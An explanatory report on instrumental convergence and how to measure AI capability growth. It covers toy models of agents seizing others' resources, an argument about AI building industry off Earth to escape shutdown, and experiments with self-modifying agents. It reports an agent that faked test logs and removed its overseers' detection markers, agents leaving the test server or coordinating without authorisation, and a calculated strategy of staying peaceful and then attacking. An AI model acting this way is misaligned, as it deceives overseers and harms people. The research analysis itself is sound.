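Tarsney argues that power, as he defines it, isn't inherently rivalrous. He imagines a group of friends who all like the same pizza toppings and are so deferential that each would go along with anything another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, because each could bring about any choice of toppings. Once they want different things and stop deferring, one person can be sure of getting a topping only if nobody else can prevent it. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others becomes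 a convergent goal.

A second pizza would remove much of this conflict. Suppose one friend insists on mushrooms and another on peppers, and each can now order their own pizza. Neither has absolute power, since neither controls the other's toppings, but both get all they want if each cares only about their own pizza. An invention that lets agents stop sharing something can therefore reduce conflict without giving anyone control over everything, though it doesn't help an agent that also cares what the others get.

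### Building somewhere else

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, applies a similar idea to advanced AI. He thinks arguments about AI takeover often assume that Earth is the only place worth controlling. Machines don't need air or mild weather, so a capable system could build its own industry elsewhere, perhaps on Mars, which has carbon dioxide, water ice and minerals. It would depend on Earth for precision parts at first, but less so over time.

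Potapov starts from a model by Saklakov in which humans may shut an agent down at any step, and the agent can end that risk by confronting them, at a one-time loss to itself. Potapov argues that an off-Earth base lets the agent reduce the risk peacefully. He argues that the base also makes early confrontation more damaging to the agent, since a conflict would cut off supplies when the agent needs them most. He presents this as a qualitative argument and doesn't prove it.

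A rough calculation suggests how strong the effect could be. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 per step, has γ = 0.99, and faces a 1% risk of shutdown after each step. Its expected discounted reward is about 50 if it stays under human control and 100 if it runs without that risk, so confrontation is worthwhile if it reduces this reward by less than about 50. If the agent could move out of reach in 20 steps, staying peaceful would be worth about 84, and confrontation would be worthwhile only if the reduction were less than 16. If the move took 100 steps, the threshold would still be 43. A peaceful exit therefore weakens the incentive for confrontation much more when it is quick, and Potapov expects such a project to take several decades to a century.

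The peace might also be temporary. Once its factories are on Mars, the agent no longer needs supplies from Earth, so it would lose less in a conflict. Potapov replies that it would also have less to fight about, because shutdown and dependence on human infrastructure would no longer threaten it. This answers the worry about an agent that mainly wants to be left alone, but it is less convincing for one that seeks nearly all available resources, as in Turner's thesis, because that agent would want both Mars and Earth. Potapov accepts that building off Earth doesn't solve alignment, and that humans might find it hard to commit to cooperating with such a system.

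### Neighbours who invent

Other people can also be a source of options. A reader of Gallow's draft asked whether an agent that prefers to leave less to chance would want to eliminate other agents, since the world would be more predictable without them. Gallow replied that an agent trying to eliminate people would have to respond to their unpredictable resistance, so its plan may leave more to chance. He added that other agents tend to force decisions, so the bias towards more choices may favour keeping people around. He did not know which effect would be larger.

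In replying, Gallow counts unwelcome choices as well as welcome ones, including the decisions forced on someone who faces a new threat every morning. Neighbours are more useful when they invent things. Suppose two groups each have ten kinds of thing, with none in common. They can form 2,026 combinations of two or more things separately, but more than a million if they share. An agent could take its neighbours' things and get rid of the neighbours. It would then lose only what they would have invented later, and whether that loss is large enough to deter it depends on the numbers.

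Suppose an agent produces 1 unit per step, and its neighbours have twice as much land and machinery as it does. It can spend one step seizing everything. From then on it produces 3 units per step, but nobody is left to invent anything, and the agent can't invent on its own. Alternatively, it can leave the neighbours alone and copy their inventions, which raise its output by a fraction s at every step. With γ = 0.9, seizing is worth

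0.9 × 3/(1 − 0.9) = 27,

and living alongside them is worth

1/(1 − 0.9(1 + s)).

For s = 5%, this comes to 18.2, so the agent should seize. For s = 8%, it comes to 35.7, so the agent should leave them alone. The two options are equally good at about 7%. An agent with γ = 0.99 should leave them alone if s is above 0.7%, because it gives more weight to inventions far in the future.

Under the earlier test for machines, seizing is an investment with m = 3. An argument that most goals favour whatever multiplies output therefore supports taking as much as making, unless it also includes what the agent loses by taking. For example, if the agent would lose everything in a failed attack, then at s = 5% it should attack only if its chance of success is above 67%.

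An agent that leaves its neighbours alone now may still seize their property later. Suppose their inventions raise the agent's output by 8% per step for 20 steps and then stop. Living alongside them forever is worth 21.1 to the agent, and seizing their property at once is worth 27. Copying their inventions for 20 steps and then seizing everything is worth more than either, at 30.8. Observers who saw 20 peaceful steps could easily mistake this agent for one that would never attack.

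The neighbours are also in danger if the agent learns to invent as well as they do, because their inventions protect them only while it can't replace them. Suppose s is 5% and the agent could keep up that rate of growth without them. Seizing their property would then be worth 49 instead of 27, while leaving them alone would be worth 18.2. Even at higher rates of growth, the agent would lose only the one step it takes to seize the property.

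## How can growth in capability be measured without a list of states?

If a machine doubles an agent's output, the gain in capability is easy to measure. Many inventions are harder to measure because they let an agent do something new. POWER requires a reward for every state, so it can't measure the gain from a technology that is missing from the model.

Several other measures do not need a complete list of states. We can compare them by asking four questions. Does the measure need some other list, such as a list of tasks? Do trivial duplicates, like the million brass tokens, inflate it? Can we compare this year's reading with last year's? Does the reading rise when an agent makes a new option for itself?

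### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, measures how much an agent's actions can affect what its sensors later register. It treats the world as a communication channel, with a sequence of n actions A going in at one end and a sensor reading S coming out at the other. Somebody who sees only the reading can work out something about the actions. The amount, in bits, is the mutual information

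I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S|A),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the reading beforehand and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once the actions are known. Empowerment in state r is the capacity of this channel, the largest amount that any way of choosing the actions can produce:

E_n(r) = max_{p(a)} I(A; S | r).

The survey *Empowerment* (2013) stresses that this maximum describes what the agent could do, not what it will do.

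If every action has one definite result, H(S|A) is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. An agent that can produce four different readings has 2 bits of empowerment. A tool that raises the number to eight adds one bit, and adding another bit requires eight more readings.

An invention can also raise empowerment without making any new results possible. Suppose a machine has a lever with two positions and does the opposite of what the lever indicates one time in ten. Its operator has 0.53 bits of empowerment. A repair that reduces the errors to one in a hundred raises this to 0.92 bits.

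### What the sensors miss

An experimenter can calculate empowerment without listing the states of the world. This takes only the probability of each sensor reading after each sequence of actions, which the experimenter can estimate by trial. But a robot whose camera has 100 by 100 black-or-white pixels can never have more than 10,000 bits of empowerment, whatever it builds, unless it improves the camera. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves more generally that an agent's empowerment over its observations can equal its empowerment over the states behind them only if its sensors can tell apart the final states it would use.

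Better sensors raise an agent's measured empowerment even if the agent can't do anything new. Suppose an agent can make four chemicals, but its sensors can't tell the first from the second or the third from the fourth. It has 1 bit of empowerment. If it builds a detector that tells all four apart, it has 2 bits. A designer can also restrict the sensor. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), the sensor determines which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control.

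Comparisons over time also depend on how much noise the modeller assumes. In a continuous world without noise, an agent could distinguish infinitely many positions, so its empowerment would be infinite. *C-STEP* (2026) avoids this by adding a small random error to the result. When the result is a single number, halving this error adds one bit of empowerment in every state. That leaves the ranking of states unchanged, but a rise of one bit between two years could be due entirely to a different assumption about noise.

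The number of steps, n, determines whether building something counts as growth. Suppose an agent needs three steps to build the tool that raises its results from four to eight, and one step to use it. At n = 1, its empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3 when the tool is ready. At n = 4, the agent can build and use the tool within the horizon, so it has at least 3 bits from the start. A very patient agent's POWER has the same drawback of counting the tool before it is built. An experimenter who estimates the probabilities only from what the agent has done so far would not count the tool until the agent had built it.

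### Two cases that mislead

Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n, the number of steps, is arbitrary and that the measured value may never converge as n grows. For example, suppose a robot starts in a hall and must move at every step, first into either of two rooms and then back to the hall. It can be in either room after an odd number of steps but only in the hall after an even number, so the value alternates between 1 bit and 0. POWER, by contrast, approaches a limit as the agent becomes more patient.

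They also show that two positions can have the same empowerment at every horizon even when one gives more control. Suppose an agent has soup or salad for lunch and fish or rice for dinner. In one house, fish always follows soup and rice always follows salad, while in another the agent can choose each meal freely. Both houses offer two possible lunches and two possible dinners, so the agent's empowerment is 1 bit at either meal. But if the four dishes have independent rewards, uniform between 0 and 1, the agent can get an average total of 1.33 from the two meals in the second house and only 1.23 in the first.

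Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring the agent's influence on whole trajectories, instead of on a single later state, could fix this. The first house then allows two different days and the second allows four, which gives 1 bit and 2 bits.

### Influence that serves no goal

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that a serious problem remains even with whole trajectories. In its example, a robot decides which of two sets of controls will work for a person over three steps. One set has seven switches that don't affect anything the person wants. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other set lets the person reach any of four goals at the first, second or third step, or not at all, which makes 13 histories,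 or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches.

The brass tokens raise the same problem. An agent that can put any one of a million numbered tokens on a shelf scores almost 20 bits, while the agent that can build any one of ten machines scores 3.3. The score would also be distorted if the agent's sensors included a film of its button presses. With two buttons and two presses left, an agent in a locked cell could still make four different films, so it would score 2 bits.

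Empowerment does relate to goals under stronger assumptions. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) considers environments with finitely many states and rewards that are equally likely to point in any direction. It proves that a state's empowerment then gives a lower bound on how well an agent starting there can adapt to a new reward.

This guarantee fails in continuous environments, where a state can have unlimited empowerment and almost no room to adapt. Suppose an agent can place a bead at any of a million distinguishable points along one millimetre. Its empowerment is almost 20 bits, but if the reward changes by no more than 0.01 over that millimetre, the agent can gain no more than 0.01 by choosing the best point. The convex hull of the agent's options would hardly grow in this case, but a modeller needs a list of features to draw it.

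### Estimates for language-model agents

Ji and colleagues distinguish potential empowerment, the maximum in the formula, from effective empowerment, the influence that a particular way of behaving actually has on the future. A hiker on a peak could go down any side, so the peak has high potential empowerment. Effective empowerment is high if the hiker has skills that each lead down a different route.

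Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimate effective empowerment from records of what agents did. They define it as

E = average over s_t of I(a_t; s* | s_t),

where s_t is the state at step t, a_t is the agent's action and s* is the state a random number of steps later. Their program, EELMA, learns to score how well a later observation fits the present one, compared with observations taken from other runs. It calculates this score with and without the agent's action. The average difference is an estimate of how much the action affects what follows.

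EELMA copes well with one kind of duplicate, where the same state is worded differently. A text environment may describe one position as "the agent is at (1,2)" or "located at x=1, y=2", and a program that counts strings would treat these as different states. EELMA first converts text into numerical representations that are similar for similar meanings. In a grid world with varied wording, its typical error was 0.048 bits, compared with 0.302 for direct counting.

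Song and colleagues also tested models such as GPT-4o and o3 on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites. On three of the four kinds of website, models with higher estimated empowerment tended to earn more reward, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. On the shopping site the two were not clearly related, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than reaching the right page.

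One of their experiments comes close to measuring a new option. They hid a site's login details on another page, so an agent had to find them before it could use the administrator's panel. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. The reading averaged 0.268 bits on steps where it typed valid details and −0.094 bits on steps where it typed invalid ones. (The approximation can be negative, although true mutual information can't.) Nobody had to list beforehand what the agent could do once logged in.

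High readings can also be misleading. A Qwen model did badly on the Reddit tasks but had high empowerment, because in 40% of its runs it had left the test server for outside websites, including the real Reddit. Song and colleagues regard this reading as artificially inflated, but it was informative for anyone looking for options that no one listed, since the agent had reached somewhere the test wasn't meant to include. In a test of customer service for a shop, high readings didn't reveal new options of this kind. Small models made up invalid tool calls and received a variety of error messages, which raised their empowerment above that of a larger model.

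### Counting the goals people can attain

A measure that includes goals can ignore useless switches. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose one for human power, which they want AI systems to protect. Let C_g be the probability, discounted for delay, that a person would attain goal g if they pursued it. The person's power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ_g C_g^ζ.

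The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so that reliable ways of attaining goals count for more than unreliable ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2. Someone who can choose between two goals and be sure of attaining either has 1 bit. If someone has an even chance of attaining each of four goals, the sum inside the logarithm with ζ = 2 is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which gives 0 bits.

The formula requires a model of the world and a list of goals, but the list can grow. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms is that adding an unattainable goal must not change the result. Suppose that before radio, a person could be sure of attaining any of seven goals, for which the formula gives 2.81 bits. After radio, the modeller adds the goal of hearing a concert in another city, which the person can also be sure of attaining, and the result rises to 3 bits. The earlier result is still correct because nobody could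 have attained the new goal then.

The probabilities also depend on how people would behave. If a villager could build a pump in principle but doesn't know how, the pump adds little to the villager's measured power. It adds more once the villager learns how. A modeller could also apply the formula to an AI agent and check whether people lose power as the agent gains it.

However, the modeller has to choose a sensible list of goals. Suppose a person can attain only one goal, but is sure of attaining it. If the modeller replaces it with 1,000 slightly different goals that the person is equally sure of attaining, the reading rises from 0 to almost 10 bits. In an earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) considered treating every state as a goal. They thought this too specific, and noted that such goals would not behave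 well if the world model became more detailed.

Empowerment and human power can rank states differently even when every outcome is a goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each and ranked the states by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with human power. The average rank correlation implies that the two rankings would order a random pair of states the same way about 79% of the time.

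They also propose a check that uses only logs, provided they record each user's goal. It compares how often users achieve their own goal with how often a session would satisfy a goal picked at random. If there are ten goals, each session satisfies one of them on average, and 90% of users get what they wanted, then the sessions contain at least 2.5 bits of information about the users' goals, out of a possible 3.3. Operators could track this figure over time, but it doesn't measure success by itself. If the system consistently gave every user something other than what they wanted, it would still be possible to infer their goals from the sessions.

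### Success on a sample of goals

A tester can also draw some goals at random and count how many the agent achieves. This requires a way to produce and check goals, but not a complete list. If an agent achieves 60 out of 100 goals, its success rate over all the goals that could have been drawn is probably between 50% and 70%.

The result depends heavily on the population of goals. If the tester adds 900 copies of a goal the agent can achieve, the agent's average rises from 60% to 96%. The problem is less obvious with real inventions. Suppose the tester instead adds 100 goals that involve a new machine, and this year's agent achieves 90 of them. Its average rises to 75%, but the new goals may simply be easier, so the tester has to try them on last year's agent as well. If that agent also achieved 60 of the old goals but achieves none of the new ones, its average is now 30%, and the 60% the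 tester published last year can't be compared with this year's 75%.

### Tasks measured in human time

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures,

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

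where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and β = 0.6, the curve gives a 50% chance on a one-hour task, 35% on a two-hour task and 23% on a four-hour task. The same model would have an 80% horizon of only 12 minutes.

New tasks can be added to this scale once somebody has timed people on them, and older models don't have to attempt every new task. Near-duplicate tasks still affect the measurement, although METR reduces their effect by giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones. The scale also needs enough tasks around the model's horizon. If a model completes nearly every task in the set, the data can't show whether its horizon is 30 hours or 300. METR (2026) warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours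 are unreliable with its current tasks.

Inventions raise a further difficulty, because the time people take to do a task depends on their tools. Adding up a long column of figures once took a clerk an hour and now takes a few seconds with a spreadsheet. If an agent invents a way to do something that no person can do, there is no human time to record, so a new tool can lengthen an agent's horizon only by helping it with tasks that people have also done.

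### Linking tests that overlap

Another way to admit new tasks is to estimate their difficulty from the models that take them. Epoch AI, a research institute, does this in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. The underlying model gives each AI system an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

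Suppose both slopes are 1 and an old test has difficulty 0. Model A scores 50% on it, so its ability is 0, and model B scores 88%, so its ability is 2. B then scores only 12% on a new test, so that test has difficulty 4. Model C scores 50% on the new test, so its ability is 4. Models A and C have never taken the same test, but we can compare them because B took both. Without B's scores, nobody could tell whether the new test was hard or model C was weak.

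This solves the problem of last year's outdated average, because the old scores remain useful after new tests arrive. But it assumes that one number describes ability on all the tests. If the old test covers algebra, the new one covers pump repair, and model B is good at algebra but bad at repairing pumps, the new test will look harder than it is. Ten almost identical algebra tests would also give algebra more weight in the index. And an agent's new invention affects its score only if it helps with some test, so somebody may have to notice the invention and write a test for it.

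### Letting a model write the tests

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, use a language model to write the tests. This "scientist" model is given earlier tasks and their results, and it proposes new tasks for another model or for itself. The program discards proposals that are too similar to existing tasks. The model being tested then attempts the new tasks, and a program or a language model judges its answers. This method produced thousands of tasks without a list written beforehand.

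The method can find abilities that the designers of a benchmark never thought of, but it is a poor measure of growth by itself. If the subject solves 30 of 50 new tasks this month and 35 of 50 different ones next month, it may have improved, or the scientist may have proposed easier tasks. To measure growth, a tester would have to keep the tasks and give them to older models as well, and could then place them on a scale like Epoch's. The method may also miss a machine that an agent invents if the scientist could not have come up with it, because no task will require the machine and the judge may not recognise it.

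### Novelty

Researchers who study open-ended evolution measure whether a system keeps producing new things, often regardless of whether those things are useful. In the definition by Hughes and colleagues, an observer's prediction loss measures how surprising each product is. The choice of loss determines which differences count. For example, an observer who tries to predict the serial number of each new brass token will keep being surprised, while one who predicts only the token's shape will soon find nothing new. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system.

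Measurements of this kind can change because the observer has changed. Hughes and colleagues imagine a person who reads Wikipedia articles in a sensible order. Each article helps with later ones until the reader's memory is full. The reader may then forget what a derivative is and find the article on the chain rule harder than before, even though the encyclopedia hasn't changed.

Researchers in artificial life have also tried to separate important novelties from trivial ones. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) compared an evolving system with a copy in which survival was random. They counted a new component as significant only if it persisted longer than it would by chance, which filters out variants that make no difference to survival.

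*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) measures progress by counting challenges. Its program invents obstacle courses and trains agents to cross them. A course adds one to the count if it is neither too easy nor too hard when the program creates it, and some agent later learns to cross it. The count doesn't show how much harder later courses are than earlier ones, and it isn't comparable with a count from a program that makes something else, such as circuits.

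### Having more options and seeking them

None of these measures shows whether an agent is trying to gain options. In the experiment with the hidden login details, GPT-4o needed the account for its tasks, so the higher reading is evidence of greater access but not of a general tendency to seek it. The failed logins had low readings because they gave the agent nothing, but an agent that keeps entering wrong passwords is plainly trying to get in.

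In some experiments, agents are programmed to increase their own empowerment. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) describes one such experiment in a world of blocks. If an agent there rearranges the blocks to give itself more options, it is doing what it was programmed to do. That doesn't show that an agent with some other goal would do the same.

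To test the claim that most goals favour new options, an experimenter could assign many goals at random and offer each agent a workshop if it gives up something small in return. The share of agents that accept would show how common the tendency is. The workshop should be no help with some of the goals. If agents with those goals accept just as often as the rest, a habit from training is a more likely explanation than the workshop's usefulness. The experimenter would need one of the measures below only to check how much the workshop added to what the agents could do.

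| Measure | What must somebody list? | Do trivial duplicates inflate it? | Are readings comparable over time? | Does it rise with options the agent made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Actions and sensor readings | Yes, if the sensors can tell them apart | With the same sensors, noise and horizon | Yes, if building takes longer than the horizon |
| EELMA | Nothing, but it needs records of many runs | Rewording hardly does, but varied error messages do | With the same environment and estimator | Yes, once the agent uses them |
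| Human power | Goals, with a model of the world | Yes, if each duplicate becomes a goal | Yes, if any added goals were unattainable before | Yes, if a goal on the list covers them |
| Average success | Nothing, but it needs a way to draw and check goals | Yes | With the same goals, or after retesting old agents | Only if they help with the sampled goals |
| Time horizon | Tasks that people have been timed on | Somewhat, despite the weighting | Yes, within the range of the tasks | Only if they help with those tasks |
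| Epoch Capabilities Index | Benchmarks with some models in common | Yes, if many tests are alike | Yes, if one ability explains the scores | Only if they help with some benchmark |
| Automated capability discovery | Nothing | Somewhat, despite the filter | Only after older models take the same tasks | Only if the scientist model thinks of a test |
| Novelty measures | Nothing, but most need an observer or a filter | Depends on the loss or filter | Only with the same observer and kind of system | Yes, and often with useless novelties too |

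## What have AI agents done where they can build new things?

In several experiments, AI agents have built shelters, tools and parts of their own software, sometimes in ways that surprised their designers. The experimenters chose the goals rather than drawing them at random, so the results are better evidence of what agents can build than of how many goals would lead them to build it.

### Boxes and ramps

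In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders got a reward of 1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers got the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and neither team got a reward. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The reward didn't depend on what the agents did with the objects.

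At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to get into the shelters. Ten million games later, the hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before the seekers could move.

Baker and colleagues expected the game to end there. But after 380 million games in total, seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. The simulation lets an agent move itself even when it isn't touching the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

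The designers had written the rule that made box riding possible, so the simulator's states already included a seeker on a moving box. But they would have counted no ways for the seekers to enter a shelter once the hiders had locked the ramps. They could still have predicted that the seekers would keep looking for a way in, just as a novice can predict the winner of a chess game without foreseeing the moves.

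Locking the ramps and boxes also took options away from the other team. This helped the team that did it because one team's gain was the other's loss, so it doesn't show that agents with unrelated goals would lock up other people's tools.

Baker and colleagues then gave the trained agents five new tasks. On three of them, these agents learned faster and scored higher than agents that started from scratch or had trained only to explore. But when the task was to build a shelter around a cylinder, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch, even though they had built shelters before. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse easily. As far as this test shows, learning to build shelters helped the agents only with the goal they learned it for.

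The agents trained only to explore got a reward for reaching states they had rarely visited. When the description of a state included only the positions of the boxes, they moved the boxes a lot. When it also included rotation and speed, they moved them much less, perhaps because small turns now counted as new states too. How much these agents did with the boxes therefore depended on which differences the experimenters chose to count. The brass tokens caused a similar problem for POWER.

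### A library of skills

In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), the language model GPT-4 plays Minecraft by writing programs. It proposes tasks for itself, with the overall aim of "discovering as many diverse things as possible". It then writes a program for each task and revises it using the game's error messages. If a separate check finds that the program worked, Voyager stores it in a library for later programs to use.

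Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. It made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds on average, its first stone tool after 11 and its first iron tool after 21. It made a diamond tool in only one of three runs, after 102 rounds. Without its skill library, it reached wood and stone about as quickly, but it needed 29 rounds for iron and never made a diamond tool.

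Minecraft's designers had written the recipe for every item, and GPT-4 already had some imperfect information about the game. It once tried to make an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and switched to a wooden one after an error message. Only the programs were new, and Wang and colleagues had built the system that produced them but hadn't written the programs themselves.

The library was useful for several goals. Wang and colleagues put Voyager in a new world, with no possessions, and gave it four new tasks, such as making a compass. With the library, it succeeded every time, and its average for each task was between 18 and 21 rounds. Without the library, the averages ranged from 26 to 36, and one of the three attempts at a diamond pickaxe failed. AutoGPT, another program that runs a language model as an agent, failed all twelve of its attempts without Voyager's library but succeeded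 in four when it could use it.

On the three tasks that Voyager always completed, the library saved about 9 rounds per task. If the library took 160 rounds to build, an agent would need to do about 19 such tasks to save that many. An agent that only had to make one compass would be better off not building the library. Voyager built its library because it was prompted to make as many discoveries as possible, so the experiment doesn't show what it would have done with a narrower goal.

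### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system whose agents edit their own programs. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead. Each agent can change its tools, instructions and working procedure, but not its underlying language model.

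The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent gets the logs of its earlier tests, proposes a new feature and writes the code for it. The system then gives the new version a coding test and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the best score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had made an editing tool that could replace a few words instead of overwriting a whole file. They had also learned to try a problem several times and choose the best answer. The designers had deliberately kept the first agent simple, so they had reason to expect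 better tools, but they left the agents to decide what to build.

These tools were useful beyond the test used to select them. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of Polyglot, about twice as much as the first agent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its language model with a later one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of a SWE-bench sample, while the first agent with the same model solved 19.0%. However, all of these were coding tasks.

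Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, and the system could build on them only because the archive had kept them. An agent that judged every invention by its immediate benefit would have dropped both. When the researchers removed the archive and always built on the latest version, the results were worse.

### A perfect score

In another run, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agents from faking tool use. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes one case in which an agent wrote a log of software tests it had never run. The log became part of the agent's input, and the agent went on as though its changes had passed.

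To detect faking, the researchers had the program add markers whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the language model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. Each agent got a score between 0 and 2. One agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Another got a perfect 2.0 after two rounds of changes, because the second change removed the markers, against instructions, while the faking continued. The researchers had hidden the code that checked for the markers, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when they left the code visible.

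The researchers had foreseen this option and forbidden it, but the agent could still take it. Unlike the editing tool, it was useful only for raising one score. It gave the agent no resources, so it is weak evidence of power-seeking. However, it disabled the researchers' method of catching the fault. They found out what the agent had done by reading the record of code changes that the system keeps for every agent.

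### Tools for making better tools

Later systems have changed how agents modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its tools while working on a problem. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, let an agent learn from several past attempts at once, including attempts by agents from other lineages. Scores have also risen, and *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a 2026 system that solved 78.3% of a set of 60 SWE-bench problems. But that system used a different language model from the Darwin Gödel Machine, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much of the gain came from anything the agents built.

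*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about general-purpose tools. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure for deciding what to change next, and designed it for coding. In *Hyperagents*, the agents can rewrite that procedure too. The researchers ran them on two other tasks, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and designing rewards to train a simulated robot. On new papers, the best agents had a median accuracy of 71%. The first agent scored zero, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format.

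The instructions allowed the agents to change any part of their code. Some wrote a program to track their results across versions and added a memory for storing lessons. One memory included a note that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and a proposal to combine it with the more balanced version 64.

The researchers then moved these agents to a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 steps, the transferred agents produced a grader that scored 0.630, while the original agent's best grader still scored 0. Transferring only the part that makes changes gave 0.620, and transferring only the part that does the tasks gave 0.100. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues credit the tracker and the memory, among other features, though they base this on a qualitative reading of the code.

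With more time, the advantage nearly disappeared. After 200 steps, during which agents could also keep improving their own procedure, those that started with the transferred tools reached 0.640 and those that started without them reached 0.610. This difference could easily be due to chance. So the tools mainly saved time, which matters most when an agent has little time.

Tools that agents made for one set of tasks helped with another, which resembles instrumental convergence. But the researchers had told the agents to improve themselves, so making better tools was already their assignment. The tasks and tests also stayed fixed, and the researchers say the results don't yet establish unbounded or accelerating improvement.

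### Survival without a goal

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a grid world where every step uses energy and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The basic prompt includes these rules but no goal.

In one test, two agents stood side by side with little energy and none to collect. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%, while the other five models never did. When the researchers added a sentence saying the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's rate fell to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that its earlier attacks may have reflected a genuine survival instinct. GPT-4o may instead have been continuing the kind of story the prompt seemed to begin. The study also seems to have run only six trials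 per condition, since every rate is a multiple of one sixth and the reported spreads fit that number. With six trials, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one, and a gap at least that large would occur about 8% of the time even if the added sentence had no effect.

In another test, the prompt told agents to fetch treasure to the north. When the route was safe, nearly all the models always complied. When it crossed a lethal poison zone, compliance fell from 100% to 33% for three models, including GPT-4o, but stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three that kept complying got about 7 steps north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, so the poison may have killed them before they reached the treasure. If so, even an agent that cared only about the treasure had no reason to enter the zone, so staying out doesn't show that an agent valued its own life.

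These agents couldn't build anything, but they could reproduce. GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to, even though doing so used 150 units of energy, three times what they got from one energy source, so keeping themselves alive can't explain it. Masumori and Ikegami think the models learned such behaviour from human writing. Behaviour learned this way could appear whatever goal an agent had, even if survival didn't help it reach that goal.

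Outside simulated worlds, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents under evaluation coordinated through a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

### An experiment with random goals

A small world would be enough to test whether most goals favour building tools or avoiding shutdown. It would need materials, a workshop that takes time to build, and machines that only the workshop can make. The experimenters should invent the materials and recipes, because a language model that knows Minecraft might build a crafting table just because players usually do.

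They would then draw several hundred goals at random and give each one to a fresh agent. They should repeat this with more than one distribution of goals, since the share of goals that favour a tool can vary so much between distributions. The goals should differ in whether the workshop helps and whether shutdown would interfere.

| Example of a goal | Does the workshop help? | Would shutdown interfere? |
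|---|---|---|
| Make as many machines as possible | Yes | Yes |
| Make one machine | Yes | Only until the machine is finished |
| Keep a wood fire burning | No | Yes |
| Pick the flower next to the starting point | No | Only until the agent has picked it |

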